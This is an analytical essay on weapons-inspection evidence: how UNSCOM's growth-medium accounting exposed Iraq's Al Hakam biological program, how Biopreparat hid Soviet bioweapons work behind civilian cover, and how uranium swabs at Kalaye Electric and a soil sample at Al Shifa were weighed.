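After the review, UNSCOM interviewed more than 50 Iraqi staff, and early in 1995 it confronted Iraq with the evidence. The April report concluded that there was "a high risk" that Iraq had bought these materials and used part of them to produce biological weapons agents. The evidence didn't support a firmer conclusion, and the same report said that UNSCOM still couldn't be sure it was monitoring all the right places.

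### Why the missing medium weighed more than the plant's appearance

Al Hakam's fermenters showed what the plant could do, and inspectors had been arguing about that for years. Growth medium can help show whether a plant grew anything, because microorganisms use it up. If 20 tonnes were gone, either something had grown on it or someone had lost, sold or destroyed it. Iraq said hospitals had used it, and inspectors could check that claim against what hospitals buy.

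The two numbers also came from different sources, since exporters had counted the medium they shipped and inspectors had counted what remained. Iraq controlled neither count, although it could have made the gap look larger by hiding some of the stock. The case built on guard towers and filters depended on what an inspector thought a feed plant should look like. French and Russian inspectors could take the missing filters as a sign of innocence, but the gap between the two counts left them much less to interpret.

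The balance could not show where the growing had happened, so inspectors needed evidence from the plant itself. The Trench explains that the amounts consumed pointed to production on an industrial scale, and few places in Iraq had the fermenters for it. Al Hakam had them, along with staff from Salman Pak and a false delivery address. These signs had been ambiguous on their own, but they became much stronger evidence once inspectors knew that someone in Iraq had grown large quantities of microorganisms.

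### The admission, and what came after Kamel

On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological weapons program and produced agents at Al Hakam, but it still denied having put them into weapons. The Christian Science Monitor describes Iraq as desperate to have sanctions lifted. Iraq could not expect that to happen while UNSCOM was reporting undisclosed weapons work.

Iraq had already confessed about Al Hakam when Hussein Kamel, who is often credited with exposing the program, fled to Jordan in August. According to the Christian Science Monitor, he confirmed the evidence about the plant without adding to it. But his defection changed what UNSCOM knew about the rest of the program, because Iraq then released a large cache of documents and acknowledged that it had filled munitions with biological agents. According to *Information on biological weapons programme reported hidden*,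 Ekeus reported on 13 October that Iraq had deployed filled bombs and missile warheads and prepared them for use. The Trench's summary says that Iraq admitted weaponization in July, but that doesn't fit the other accounts.

| | Known before Kamel's defection | Learned afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Al Hakam | Its medium, its false papers and, from July, its production of agents | More detail on the quantities and on the testing of weapons |
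| Weapons | Iraq denied having filled any | By Iraq's later count, 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads |
| Documents | Few, mostly from suppliers and other governments | A large cache that Iraq handed over |

In October, UNSCOM (1995) reported that much of the new information contradicted Iraq's earlier declarations, and that it would have to revise some of its own assessments. The revisions on the missile and chemical programs were more embarrassing, perhaps because those programs had seemed better understood than the biological one, where UNSCOM had already refused to accept Iraq's account.

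In 1997 Iraq declared that it had produced 19,180 liters of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,445 liters of concentrated anthrax spores over the whole program, along with smaller amounts of other agents. UNSCOM thought the true totals could be at least twice as high for the toxin and three times as high for anthrax. Iraq had only one production report, for 1990, to support its figures and had estimated the rest.

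UNSCOM destroyed Al Hakam in May and June 1996. Its team first checked the equipment against photographs from the year before to see whether Iraq had removed anything, then blew up the buildings, cut up the fermenters and destroyed the leftover growth medium. At Iraq's request, it spared three industrial chillers for use in hospitals. Iraq then moved one without notice and said it was for a factory production line, so UNSCOM installed a camera to monitor it.

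### Trying to close the balance

Once Iraq had admitted to making anthrax, it no longer needed to claim that the growth medium was for hospitals. UNSCOM then wanted to know how much agent Iraq had made, which required a much more precise accounting of the medium than the one that had exposed the lie. The most detailed account is UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999). It covers four main kinds of medium, about 32 of the more than 40 tonnes. All figures below are in kilograms, and the totals are sums of the rows.

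| Medium | Iraq says it received | Used for agents | Lost or wasted | Left over in 1991 | UNSCOM's minimum unaccounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casein, a milk protein | 17,554 | 7,074 | 145 | 10,335 | 460 |
| Ready-made broth | 6,036 | 4,130 | 58 | 1,848 | 80 |
| Yeast extract | 7,070 | 1,964 | 15 | 5,090 | 520 |
| Peptone, partly digested protein | 1,500 | 45 | 705 | 750 | 1,100 |
| Total | 32,160 | 13,213 | 923 | 18,023 | 2,160 |

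Iraq's own figures for growth medium balance almost perfectly. Subtracting what it used and lost from what it received leaves 18,024 kg, one kilogram more than the leftovers it declared. That is far too neat for a program that said it had few production records. UNSCOM found that Iraq had calculated the medium it used from the amount of agent it claimed to have made, and seemed to have chosen the losses so that the balance came to zero. The balance therefore can't be used to check the agent figure.

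The losses of peptone revealed this. For the other three kinds of medium, Iraq declared losses of no more than about 2% of what it had used, which is ordinary waste. For peptone, it declared losses of more than 15 times its use. Iraq said staff had moved medium to a school about 30 km away in January 1991, and that thieves had broken in and taken most of the missing peptone. Nobody had investigated the theft, and UNSCOM had reason to believe that the school had never held any medium.

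UNSCOM did its own subtraction, starting from the imports it knew about, which were at least 600 kg more than Iraq had declared. Iraq had left out several orders of peptone, including one for 100 kg, and counting them brings peptone imports to at least 1,600 kg. Iraq said it had used 45 kg, and in 1996 UNSCOM destroyed between 200 and 470 kg, depending on how far it trusted the labels. Subtracting the 45 kg and the higher figure for destruction leaves 1,085 kg, close to the published minimum of 1,100 kg.

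The 2,160 kg in the last column is only about 7% of the declared imports, but about two-thirds of the peptone was missing. UNSCOM calculated that the missing yeast extract, also about 7% of the amount imported, was enough to make more than three times the anthrax Iraq had declared. When a small amount of material can make a militarily important quantity of agent, accounting for all but a few percent of the imports is not good enough.

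An Iraqi state company that supplied hospitals had drawn up false papers to account for the growth medium that the weapons program had used. The papers listed the medium as shipped to distant regions where there had been riots, so that nobody could trace it. After Iraq's admission, UNSCOM realized that the papers might help it estimate how much medium the program had consumed, since the two amounts should match. But in July 1998 Iraq said that some of the medium had stayed at Al Hakam, which made the papers much less useful for that estimate.

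Laboratory tests confirmed that there had been anthrax at Al Hakam. UNSCOM found live spores where Iraq said it had dumped agent after killing it, although the treatment Iraq described should have left no survivors. The finding supports Iraq's admission but casts doubt on its account of how it had destroyed the rest.

UNSCOM concluded that it could not verify any part of the material balance for growth medium. The only firm figure was the amount imported, and even that was a minimum. The missing medium might have been used to make undeclared anthrax, or it might have spoiled, burned or never left a warehouse. UNSCOM said it didn't know which of these had happened, and that uncertainty mattered a great deal in 2002, when governments were judging what Iraq still had.

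### Why four years of access had not been enough

For much of that time inspectors rarely visited. UNMOVIC's footnotes date UNSCOM's second biological mission to the autumn of 1991, the third to March 1993 and the fourth to April 1994. By the end of January 1995 UNSCOM had reached its twenty-second. Other teams visited Al Hakam in between, including one numbered as a chemical mission in April 1992, but the serious effort lasted only about a year before Iraq gave in.

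More frequent visits in 1992 would probably not have settled the matter, because the prohibited production had already stopped. The Trench reports that nobody has found evidence that Iraq did forbidden biological work while it was being monitored from 1995 to 1998. Inspectors who watched Al Hakam closely would have seen people drying brewery yeast. Iraq was mainly hiding the plant's past, and perhaps what it meant to do there later. Even an accurate test could mislead inspectors. UN inspectors tested a dryer in the feed line for biological agents and correctly found none, but the plant had brought that dryer from a Mosul brewery after it started making feed.

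Before August 1995, UNSCOM's favorable conclusions about Iraq had rested mostly on "accepting Iraq's declarations at face value," as UNSCOM put it in 1999. Interviews were a poor way to check those declarations. Iraqi officials sat in and signaled to the scientists with gestures and coughs, and Tucker thought a scientist who said too much might be risking death. He also complained that governments, including his own, often withheld intelligence to protect their sources.

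But the inspectors could not have done the subtraction without access to the sites. Suppliers could tell them that 42 tonnes had gone in, but somebody had to go and count the 22 tonnes left. Kraatz-Wadsack regards unannounced visits by knowledgeable inspectors as UNSCOM's most powerful tool, and resident teams as a great help.

The inspectors may have been lucky to have import records, which later inspectors would lack. UNSCOM veterans told the Christian Science Monitor in 2002 that Iraq could by then make its own critical equipment and growth medium. Exporters would then have no record of what a plant had received, so inspectors would have to get that figure, the first number in the balance, from Iraq.

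## Biopreparat: a Soviet weapons program inside a real medicines industry

UNSCOM caught Iraq partly because Iraq bought its growth medium abroad and the exporters kept records. The Soviet Union had a large microbiological industry of its own and got its biggest fermenters from its ally East Germany, so Western export records would have shown little. Much of that industry belonged to Biopreparat, which the Soviet leadership created by decree in 1973.

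Libya and Iraq each had to make a single plant look civilian. Biopreparat had some 40 research and production facilities and managed civilian biotechnology as well as weapons work, according to Bozheyeva, Kunakbayev and Yeleukenov (1999), in *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan*. It could have shown outsiders real medicines and vaccines. Its parent body was also civilian, though accounts differ on which one it was. Bozheyeva and colleagues name the Main Administration of the Microbiological Industry. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the later inspection visits, names the Ministry of Health in one place in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) and the Ministry of Medical Industry in another, perhaps because the affiliation changed.

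Some of the scientists who promoted the program seem to have been more interested in the biology than in the weapons. For decades the agronomist Trofim Lysenko had persuaded Soviet leaders to suppress genetics. In the early 1970s most Soviet microbiologists still didn't understand molecular biology (Zilinskas, 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). In 1971 the chemist Yuri Ovchinnikov and three colleagues told the Communist Party's Central Committee that the new genetics could improve biological weapons. The scientists' motive was competition for research money, according to slides from CISSM (2013), a research center at the University of Maryland, that summarize a 2012 history by Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg. The money paid for institutes with able staff and modern equipment, which made them a better cover than a plant that dried brewery yeast.

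### Three explanations for the same institute

Biopreparat's managers called their cover stories legends. According to the CISSM slides, an institute's open legend was that it did civilian work, which was true of about 15% of its activity. Employees who needed to know more heard the closed legend, that the institute was developing defenses against biological weapons. Only people with a special clearance officially knew that the work was offensive. At Vector, the virus institute at Koltsovo in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 staff had that clearance.

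An employee who noticed that a medicines institute was growing plague bacteria would have had good reason to doubt the open legend that the work was civilian. But that employee could then accept the closed legend, that the work was defensive military research, and look no further. Defensive research also requires plague bacteria, and the Biological Weapons Convention allows it.

Nobody can be sure how many employees believed the official account of their work. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who helped found Biopreparat, remarked that only someone with milk still wet on his lips could have failed to understand what the work was for. Its purpose may have been less obvious to a laboratory assistant than to a senior insider like him. Staff also had little means of checking. Biopreparat scientists later claimed that nobody had told them about the treaty banning biological weapons. *Pravda* had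 reported that it was in force but did not print the articles containing the ban. In occasional briefings, the KGB, the Soviet security service, asserted without presenting evidence that the Americans had such a program too.

The weapons production plant at Stepnogorsk, in northern Kazakhstan, was hidden behind Progress, a working factory that made pesticides and fertilizer. Construction began in 1982. Alibek, who arrived in 1983 to run the weapons plant, writes that it took up more than half the buildings in the compound. The several thousand pesticide workers were not allowed to know what it was for. His official post was deputy director of Progress, but his secret title, "war commander" of the whole site, gave him more authority than the director. Civilian and military employees used separate entrances.

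Progress supplied the weapons plant with heat, power and some of its specialists, and the weapons plant gave Progress an improved process for making ethanol. The weapons plant also worked on developing vaccines, herbicides and medicines.

The material balance that had worked in Iraq would have been much less useful at Stepnogorsk. The plant could prepare its own growth medium, so no foreign exporter had records of how much it used. It was also one of six plants meant to begin mass production only when war threatened. Western experts estimated that it could then have made 300 metric tons of anthrax agent in ten months, but it never ran at full capacity. Most of the production it was built for had not taken place, so there was no large quantity of missing material to find.

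Stepnogorsk appeared on no public map until 1995, according to *Kazakhstan's Stepnogorsk*, an article in the Caspian Post. One resident recalled that she and many others had suspected the plant of making biological weapons, but they learned about the anthrax only after American officials became involved. They were right, but a foreign analyst who heard their suspicion could not have distinguished it from the rumors that surround any closed town.

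### What outsiders knew before 1989

Open sources offered little beyond old boasts and official denials. In 1938 Marshal Kliment Voroshilov said that the Soviet Union was "fully prepared" to use gas and bacteriological weapons against an aggressor that used them first. When the Soviet government ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975, it said it had no such weapons. Both statements could have been true, since the country might have disarmed between 1938 and 1975.

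In April 1979, people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, began to die of anthrax after spores escaped from a production plant at a Defense Ministry institute and drifted over part of the city and six villages. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western experts never accepted this and suspected a leak from a microbiology laboratory, according to The Guardian (2001), which puts the number of deaths at 68.

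The meat story was false but plausible. Zilinskas cites figures showing that anthrax killed 30,500 domestic animals in the Soviet Union in 1947 and 3,500 in 1960, so an outbreak from infected meat was quite possible. Ruling it out would have required medical records or access to the city, and the Soviet government controlled both. The Carter and Reagan administrations raised the matter six or seven times, and the Soviet foreign ministry replied that they were harming the treaty. In the late 1980s Piotr Burgasov, a general who had been deputy head of the country's biological defense program, was still presenting the official account in Geneva and the United States.

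Even a proven leak would have incriminated only the military institute in Sverdlovsk, not the medicines industry. The accident gave the West its best evidence, but it also led Soviet officials to move the anthrax work to Stepnogorsk, further under civilian cover. They transferred specialists and equipment there between 1984 and 1987.

The Reagan administration weakened its case by also accusing the Soviet Union of supplying mycotoxins, poisons made by molds, for a weapon known as yellow rain. According to the CISSM slides, the Soviet program never produced any. A neutral government in the mid-1980s could not easily have known that the Americans were right about Sverdlovsk and wrong about yellow rain.

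Kelly writes that by then Britain and the United States had an "impressive catalogue" of intelligence on Soviet biological weapons work. He doesn't describe its contents, and he mentions satellite images mainly as an aid in judging defectors' accounts and planning visits. At Stepnogorsk, satellite images could have shown a guarded compound with a railway spur, but they would also have shown a real pesticide factory. The bunkers for filling and storing weapons looked from outside like small grassy hills. An analyst who recognized them might well have asked why a pesticide maker needed bunkers, but could not have learned the answer from the images alone.

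### Two men from the inside

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of the Institute of Ultrapure Preparations in Leningrad, defected to Britain. The institute was one of Biopreparat's main weapons research centers, and he told the British what it was for. According to The Guardian, they were cautious about his account at first because few people in the West had heard of him. But it described specific buildings and projects that officials could check. Kelly says that only this made the intelligence credible enough to get the attention of President Bush and Prime Minister Thatcher, who confronted the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. In Iraq, by contrast, Hussein Kamel defected after UNSCOM had already forced the admission about Al Hakam.

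On 15 May 1990 Britain and the United States formally complained to Moscow. Biopreparat and the commission that oversaw Soviet weapons production drafted the denial. When Alibek, by then Biopreparat's deputy director, delivered it to the foreign ministry, Deputy Foreign Minister Victor Karpov said he knew none of it was true.

Other diplomats probably knew much less than Karpov. The CISSM slides name only four people who knew everything: Gorbachev, the defense minister, the head of the KGB and the party secretary for the defense industry, Lev Zaikov. Even Zaikov's three-page memorandum explaining the program to Gorbachev contained some disinformation. A Soviet ambassador who denied the program might have been sincere, so foreigners could learn very little from his manner.

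By November 1986 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, was planning to destroy the country's biological weapons stocks, because the chemical weapons treaty then under negotiation would bring foreign inspectors to Soviet sites. It set a deadline of 18 months, which the military and Biopreparat repeatedly extended. Between 1989 and 1991 Soviet workers destroyed the stocks and removed the machines for filling bomblets, though advanced research went on. The prospect of inspections under the chemical weapons treaty had pushed Soviet leaders to scale back their violations of the biological weapons treaty, but it also led them to destroy the most damaging evidence.

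Alibek took part for the Soviet side in the first exchange of inspection visits, then moved to the United States in the fall of 1992.

### The visits of January 1991

Under British and American pressure, Gorbachev invited the two governments to send a joint team to Biopreparat facilities. Negotiations over access, vaccinations and the size of the team dragged on, and Kelly writes that this gave Soviet officials time to clean up and prepare cover stories. In January 1991 the team visited four institutes that Pasechnik knew well. Kelly reports these exchanges at three of them.

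| Institute | What the visitors met | What the hosts said | What bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obolensk | Locked plague laboratories and aerosol test chambers | That quarantine rules forbade entry | Kelly calls this reason spurious |
| Koltsovo | Technical staff who said they were working on smallpox | Senior officials contradicted them | The officials couldn't account for the smallpox virus that was there |
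| Leningrad | Chambers for testing aerosols, some of them with explosives | That they were for agricultural projects | Farmers have no evident need to spread anything with explosives |
| Leningrad | Milling machines inside containment | That they were for grinding salt | Salt is harmless to the person grinding it |

The salt story is the easiest to see through because it explains the machine but not the containment around it. The quarantine rule was harder to dispute on the spot, because a laboratory working with plague may really need to exclude visitors, and a team that insisted on entering could have looked reckless. At Koltsovo, the visitors learned most from staff whose answers differed from their superiors'. A medicines institute had little ordinary reason to study smallpox, which no longer occurred in nature.

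Kelly concludes that the visits in Russia confirmed Western assessments without producing a "smoking gun". The teams could hardly examine documents, and they argued with their hosts about samples. Their reports are still classified, so readers depend on the recollections of Kelly, who was also an adviser to the British government. But Alibek, who had been one of the hosts, later confirmed that the Soviet side had deceived the visitors.

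### Why the visits lapsed

By late 1990 the Soviets were asking for visits in return. In December 1991 a Soviet team toured four American sites, three of which had contributed to the weapons program that the United States ended in 1969. The team saw decaying bunkers and derelict filling lines and claimed that the Americans were keeping their capability in reserve. Kelly regards this as an obvious attempt to match the Western accusations. The claim was hard to disprove completely, because a ruin and a plant in reserve can contain some of the same equipment, but the condition of that equipment was the best evidence against it.

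Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, ordered an end to the offensive program in April 1992. Russia then told the United Nations that all such work had stopped on the day of his decree, but The Spectator (1993) reported evidence that the deceit continued. Another defector from the Leningrad institute came forward in the summer of 1992. Britain and the United States complained again, and in September the three countries signed what became known as the Trilateral Agreement.

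It allowed visits to any nonmilitary biological site with about a day's notice. In November, British and American observers attended a Russian inquiry into the Leningrad institute. The observers ended up asking the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The inquiry found nothing improper in the institute's current work.

In October 1993 and January 1994 the teams visited four facilities. At Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk they found signs of work done since the treaty took effect: large-scale production in hardened buildings, aerosol test chambers, more containment than the current products needed, and space for weapons-filling lines. Space without machines is weak evidence on its own, but the removals of 1989 to 1991 would have left such space behind.

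The visitors also had trouble establishing where a site ended. Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organizations of concern, but the Russians insisted on legal boundaries and would open a neighboring facility only if the visitors gave up another of their four visits. Such a rule is very useful to a state that hides a weapons section behind a civilian factory, because inspectors can use up their visit on the factory. Stepnogorsk was by then in independent Kazakhstan, and the three governments never agreed on access to sites in other countries.

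The Russians made their return visits in February and March 1994, including to two sites of the drug company Pfizer and to the British firm Evans Medical in Liverpool. They suspected Evans of making anthrax. It had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops, and easily explained this with official advisers at hand. Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that it admitted the Russians only after Vice President Al Gore intervened. Its old plant at Vigo, Indiana, did have facilities for growing anthrax and filling weapons, but they plainly dated from the Second World War. Pfizer was innocent yet strongly resisted inspection, so refusal alone is a poor indicator of a weapons program. Kelly thinks the industry's anger contributed to Washington's 2001 rejection of a protocol for checking compliance with the biological treaty.

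The governments spent the rest of 1994 arguing about rules. Visits were to last no more than two days, with objectives agreed in advance. The Americans and British gave a confidential account of their own former programs. Russia did not give its account until October, and it fell far short of what they expected. Russia also asked for access to American military medical laboratories overseas. The CISSM slides blame the Russian military and its allies in the weapons industry for using these demands to end the process. Kelly thinks both sides lost their resolve, and notes that Washington did not answer an April 1996 letter from the Russian foreign minister. The two explanations are compatible, since Western leaders had other business with Yeltsin and did not want to weaken him.

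Reciprocity distracted attention from Russia and let it make counter-accusations. Kelly concedes that it also kept the process going and may have helped Moscow persuade its institute directors to admit foreigners at all. The Americans and British never got into the military institutes.

### How far to trust an insider

Pasechnik and Alibek were credible partly because of the jobs they had held. Pasechnik had run an institute, and Alibek could describe how the whole organization fitted together. They were also admitting to their own work. But a defector may exaggerate to make himself more valuable to his new hosts, so checks against other evidence mattered more.

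Several sources supported Pasechnik's account. Visiting teams confirmed what he had said about the sites they saw. Alibek supported him too, although not quite independently, because he had helped deliver the Soviet reply to accusations based on Pasechnik's information. The Russian government admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. Kazakhstan, which had no reason to protect Moscow's secret, let American specialists into Stepnogorsk, where they could compare Alibek's account with the buildings themselves. In December 1996 Kazakhstan and the United States signed a contract to dismantle the equipment there designed for military production.

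Alibek's claims are weaker when they concern things he did not run. The CISSM slides reject his account of biological warheads for the SS-18, a Soviet intercontinental missile. They report that American intelligence agencies don't believe the weapon existed and that he did not mention it when officials debriefed him. Work on such a warhead began in the 1970s but stalled. His memoir also repeats the allegation that Soviet forces spread tularemia, a bacterial disease, at Stalingrad in 1942. The slides call this allegation spurious. Alibek was not yet born in 1942, so he was inferring what had happened.

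According to Zilinskas, even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know what the top leadership had decided. They learned much of what they knew about the military side from military scientists, while working or relaxing with them. Their testimony is therefore good evidence of what a laboratory did, but not of how the general staff meant to use the results. The CISSM slides still list the intended targets as an unresolved question, and report that every agent the Soviet Union stockpiled came from older methods, not from genetic engineering. Kelly places Biopreparat at the edge of a program whose center was military, though readers of Alibek's memoir might suppose that it had armed the Soviet forces.

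CISSM reports that, besides defectors' accounts, Leitenberg and Zilinskas used interviews with other Soviet scientists and managers, Central Committee papers, and declassified American and British documents. These other sources show, for instance, that the Politburo was discussing the weapons stocks in 1986, which Pasechnik could not have established from his institute.

According to the slides, the Soviet Union cheated successfully for 18 years, which matches the time between signing the treaty in 1972 and the formal complaint of 1990. Biopreparat's cover lasted 16 years, from its founding until Pasechnik's defection. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, dates the disclosure of the program's full size to the defections of 1989 and 1992.

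The military institutes have stayed closed longer. FAS reports that Russian law makes it a crime to disclose information about the old offensive program. Zilinskas wrote in 2016 that high-level officials under President Vladimir Putin had gone back to calling the program purely defensive. He added that none of the officers who ran the military side had ever spoken about it except to deny that it existed or was offensive.

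## Samples and false alarms: Kalaye Electric, Al Shifa and other disputed sites

British and American officials took Pasechnik seriously because they could check his account against particular buildings and projects. Outsiders have to check a sample of dust or soil too, even though a second laboratory can repeat the first one's measurement. They need to know who held it on the way to the laboratory, whether other samples gave the same result, whether something innocent could have left the same trace, and whether anyone without a stake in the answer did the testing. Inspectors could answer most of these questions about the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran in 2003, but hardly anyone outside the US government could answer them about the Al Shifa medicine factory in Khartoum, which American missiles destroyed in 1998.

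### Uranium at Kalaye Electric

Kalaye Electric was reportedly nominally a clock company, but its workshop in Tehran made parts for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to raise its share of the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, most power reactors need a few percent, and bombs normally need about 90%. Iran had to declare its nuclear material, and any plant that enriched it, to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons.

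Kalaye Electric's civilian cover failed before anyone took a sample there. In February 2003 Iran acknowledged the centrifuge parts and now claimed only that nobody had tested them with nuclear material at the company or anywhere else in the country. The IAEA's director general described what happened next in two reports to the agency's board, both titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* and dated 26 August and 10 November 2003.

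In March Iran refused to let inspectors into one of the workshop's buildings, saying it was a storeroom and no keys were available. In July it refused to let them take samples. When it agreed in August, the inspectors noticed that the premises had changed considerably since their first visit. Iran said it was turning the storeroom into a laboratory. The August report, written before the results came back, warned that the changes might make the sampling less accurate.

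The samples still contained particles of both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium, and neither matched anything Iran had declared. A negative result would have meant little, because the refit could have removed traces of uranium. But the refit did not weaken the positive result, since it could hardly have introduced enriched uranium into the building.

It was also easy to defend. Inspectors had taken the samples openly, on dates both sides knew, and they gave Iran the results and asked for an explanation. They also did not depend on one building, because samples from Natanz, where Iran was building its enrichment plants, had already shown highly enriched particles, even though the inspectors took them before Iran said it had brought any nuclear material there. Several laboratories in the IAEA's network were analyzing those samples.

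Iran said the particles had arrived on centrifuge parts bought abroad. This was possible, but it contradicted Iran's earlier statement that the program was homegrown and relied on published information. In August Iran admitted that the program had begun in 1985, 12 years earlier than it had said, and that it had obtained centrifuge drawings through a foreign intermediary. It later said it had bought about 2,000 parts and subassemblies abroad.

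The IAEA had good reason to take such an explanation seriously. Iran had suggested that depleted uranium found in earlier samples from another site might have come from shielded containers sent from other countries. The IAEA compared those samples with others taken in the countries concerned and concluded that Iran could be right. It now checked the centrifuge parts in the same way, asking for a list of imported and domestic components and then sampling all the major ones. After two more years of work, it reported in September 2005 that its results tended to support Iran's explanation for most of the highly enriched particles.

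So anyone who concluded from the swabs that Iran was making highly enriched uranium at Kalaye Electric would probably have been wrong. But Iran had lied about the workshop, and the best proof came from a material balance. In 1991 it had imported 1,005 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use, and inspectors found 1.9 kg missing from two small cylinders. Iran blamed leaking valves and summer heat of up to 55°C. The IAEA's centrifuge experts thought Iran could not have reached the technical level they saw at Natanz without testing machines with the gas.

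In October Iran admitted that it had used the missing 1.9 kg of gas to test centrifuges at Kalaye Electric between 1999 and 2002, reaching an enrichment of 1.2%. Early that month it had told inspectors that the workshop's centrifuges were scrap, but at the end of the month it showed them the machines, which had been stored elsewhere in Tehran. The missing gas was only about 0.2% of the import, far less than the gaps UNSCOM had struggled with in Iraq. It was convincing evidence because the swabs and the engineering judgment supported the same conclusion, and neither depended on weighing the cylinders.

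The samples had exposed undeclared enrichment, but they couldn't show what Iran wanted it for. The November report said there was no evidence to date that the undeclared work was related to nuclear weapons, but that, given Iran's record of concealment, the IAEA would need time before it could conclude that the program was exclusively peaceful.

Iran went further at Lavisan-Shian, a Defense Ministry site in Tehran, which it bulldozed before the IAEA could visit. Iran said the ministry had returned the land to the city after a dispute. Arms Control Wonk (2012), a nuclear policy blog, recounts that the site had drawn suspicion because it had bought two whole-body counters, which measure radioactivity inside a person. Inspectors later found uranium particles on vacuum equipment once stored there. This evidence was weaker than the swabs from Kalaye Electric, because equipment can carry particles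 from one place to another.

### One soil sample in Khartoum

On 20 August 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed the Al Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. Bombs had exploded at the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania about two weeks earlier, and the US government blamed Osama bin Laden, who had once lived in Khartoum. The factory had been open for little more than a year and employed over 300 people, according to ZNetwork's *The 25th Anniversary of a Shameful Act of US State Terrorism*. The strike killed one of them and wounded eleven.

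US officials said that soil secretly taken from near the Al Shifa plant contained EMPTA, a compound used in making the nerve agent VX. CBS News reported their claim that EMPTA's only known use was in nerve gas, and described thousands of bottles and pill packages in the ruins. *The US Bombs a Suspected Qaeda-Run Chemical Plant in Sudan*, a column from the time reprinted by The Nation, says the administration had also claimed that the factory made no medicines, but backed away from that claim within days. If the officials who chose the target believed it, they knew little about the plant beyond what the soil sample showed.

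According to *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999), an article in a chemistry magazine, a CIA operative collected the sample, supposedly two months before the attack, and a laboratory analyzed it a month later. Officials released little else about how it was handled. The US Department of Defense's *Kuwaiti Girls' School* (March 1998) had described the department's criteria for investigating reports that troops had been exposed to chemical weapons. They included a detailed written record of conditions at the site and a record of who had held the evidence on its way to the laboratory. A spy can't easily keep such records, and his government may have to keep them secret to protect him. Either way, nobody outside the government could check that the soil came from where the operative said it did.

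Accounts differ slightly on where the Al Shifa soil was collected. Officials wrote that it was found next to the plant, while the journalist Roy Gutman, quoted in 911plus, a collection of quotations about the 9/11 attacks, writes that the operative took a single sample across the road. The particles at Kalaye Electric were inside the workshop, but soil from outside a factory may contain chemicals that a neighbor or a passing truck left behind.

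With only one sample, nobody could repeat the finding, and repetition was especially important because EMPTA seems to break down quickly in soil. One of the laboratories that later tested soil for the factory's owner added EMPTA to Sudanese soil to see how long it lasted. Much of it had broken down after a day, and less than 2% was left after five. At that rate, almost none should have survived in the CIA's sample for a month. Someone may have dried or chilled that sample to preserve it, or the original amount may have been large, but outsiders could not find out.

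Officials said that EMPTA had no innocent use. The World Socialist Web Site (1998), which opposed the strike, cites a *New York Times* report that the agency overseeing the chemical weapons treaty had contradicted them. That agency was presumably the OPCW, whose chemists were in a good position to know. A possible commercial use does not show that anyone in Khartoum was using EMPTA that way, but it contradicts the claim that the compound could only mean nerve gas. Iranian officials had offered a specific innocent source, which the IAEA could test, whereas Sudan and the factory's owner denied that there had been any EMPTA at all.

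Al Shifa's owner, Salah Idris, commissioned his own study, overseen by Thomas Tullius, chairman of the chemistry department at Boston University. Tullius's team took samples from 13 places, including the intact septic tank, where chemicals from all over the plant would have collected, according to the World Socialist Web Site (1999). The laboratories tested for EMPTA and for EMPA, the compound it breaks down into, and found neither.

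The absence of EMPA is stronger evidence against EMPTA production at Al Shifa than the absence of EMPTA itself. Rouhi explains that EMPA should last for years in soil, since British scientists found a very similar breakdown product of sarin in a Kurdish village four years after a gas attack. If Al Shifa had been making EMPTA, its drains should still have contained traces of EMPA a few months later.

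The study has weaknesses too. Idris paid for it and had an interest in the result, and his team sampled a site that missiles had wrecked. It is also weak evidence against a smaller claim, such as that someone briefly stored a few drums near the fence. No neutral body ever tested the soil. Sudan asked the UN Security Council to authorize an inspection, but according to Human Rights Watch, the Council did not take up the request. Sudan later seems to have dropped it. The OPCW had no right to inspect either, because Sudan had not yet joined the chemical weapons treaty.

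### How strong was the case for the strike?

In April 2000 President Clinton, reading about the mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, asked whether the CIA had also picked the wrong target in Sudan. *Response to the President Concerning the Al-Shifa Target* (Clarke and McCarthy, 2000), drafted by two members of his National Security Council staff, is the best surviving statement of the government's reasoning. It defends the strike on the grounds that Bin Laden had shown he would kill Americans, wanted chemical weapons, and had helped pay for Sudan's Military Industries Corporation, which ran the country's chemical weapons work. It adds that the sample tied the plant to VX and that the intelligence agencies judged that the plant belonged to the corporation.

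But according to the draft, the agencies inferred the factory's link to the corporation partly from the soil sample, along with the corporation's role in chemical weapons and bin Laden's ties to it. So the plant's supposed ownership was hardly separate evidence against it. The suspicion of Iraqi help also rested partly on the sample, because Iraq was the only other country that Washington knew had tried to make VX using EMPTA. Managers from Al Shifa had met Iraqi officials connected with the VX program, which is separate evidence. But the factory had also signed a contract to supply Iraq with veterinary drugs, which could explain why they met. According to the UN, the factory never delivered the drugs.

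Without the sample, the evidence is mostly testimony about money. A defector who had managed bin Laden's finances said bin Laden had invested in the factory, and another source said bin Laden owned it. The general manager lived in a house that bin Laden had once occupied. When Washington fired the missiles, it did not know that Idris had bought the plant. Sources later called Idris a front man for bin Laden, though a few said the two had no connection. Even if Idris was a front man, the plant could have been an ordinary medicine factory that bin Laden owned as an investment.

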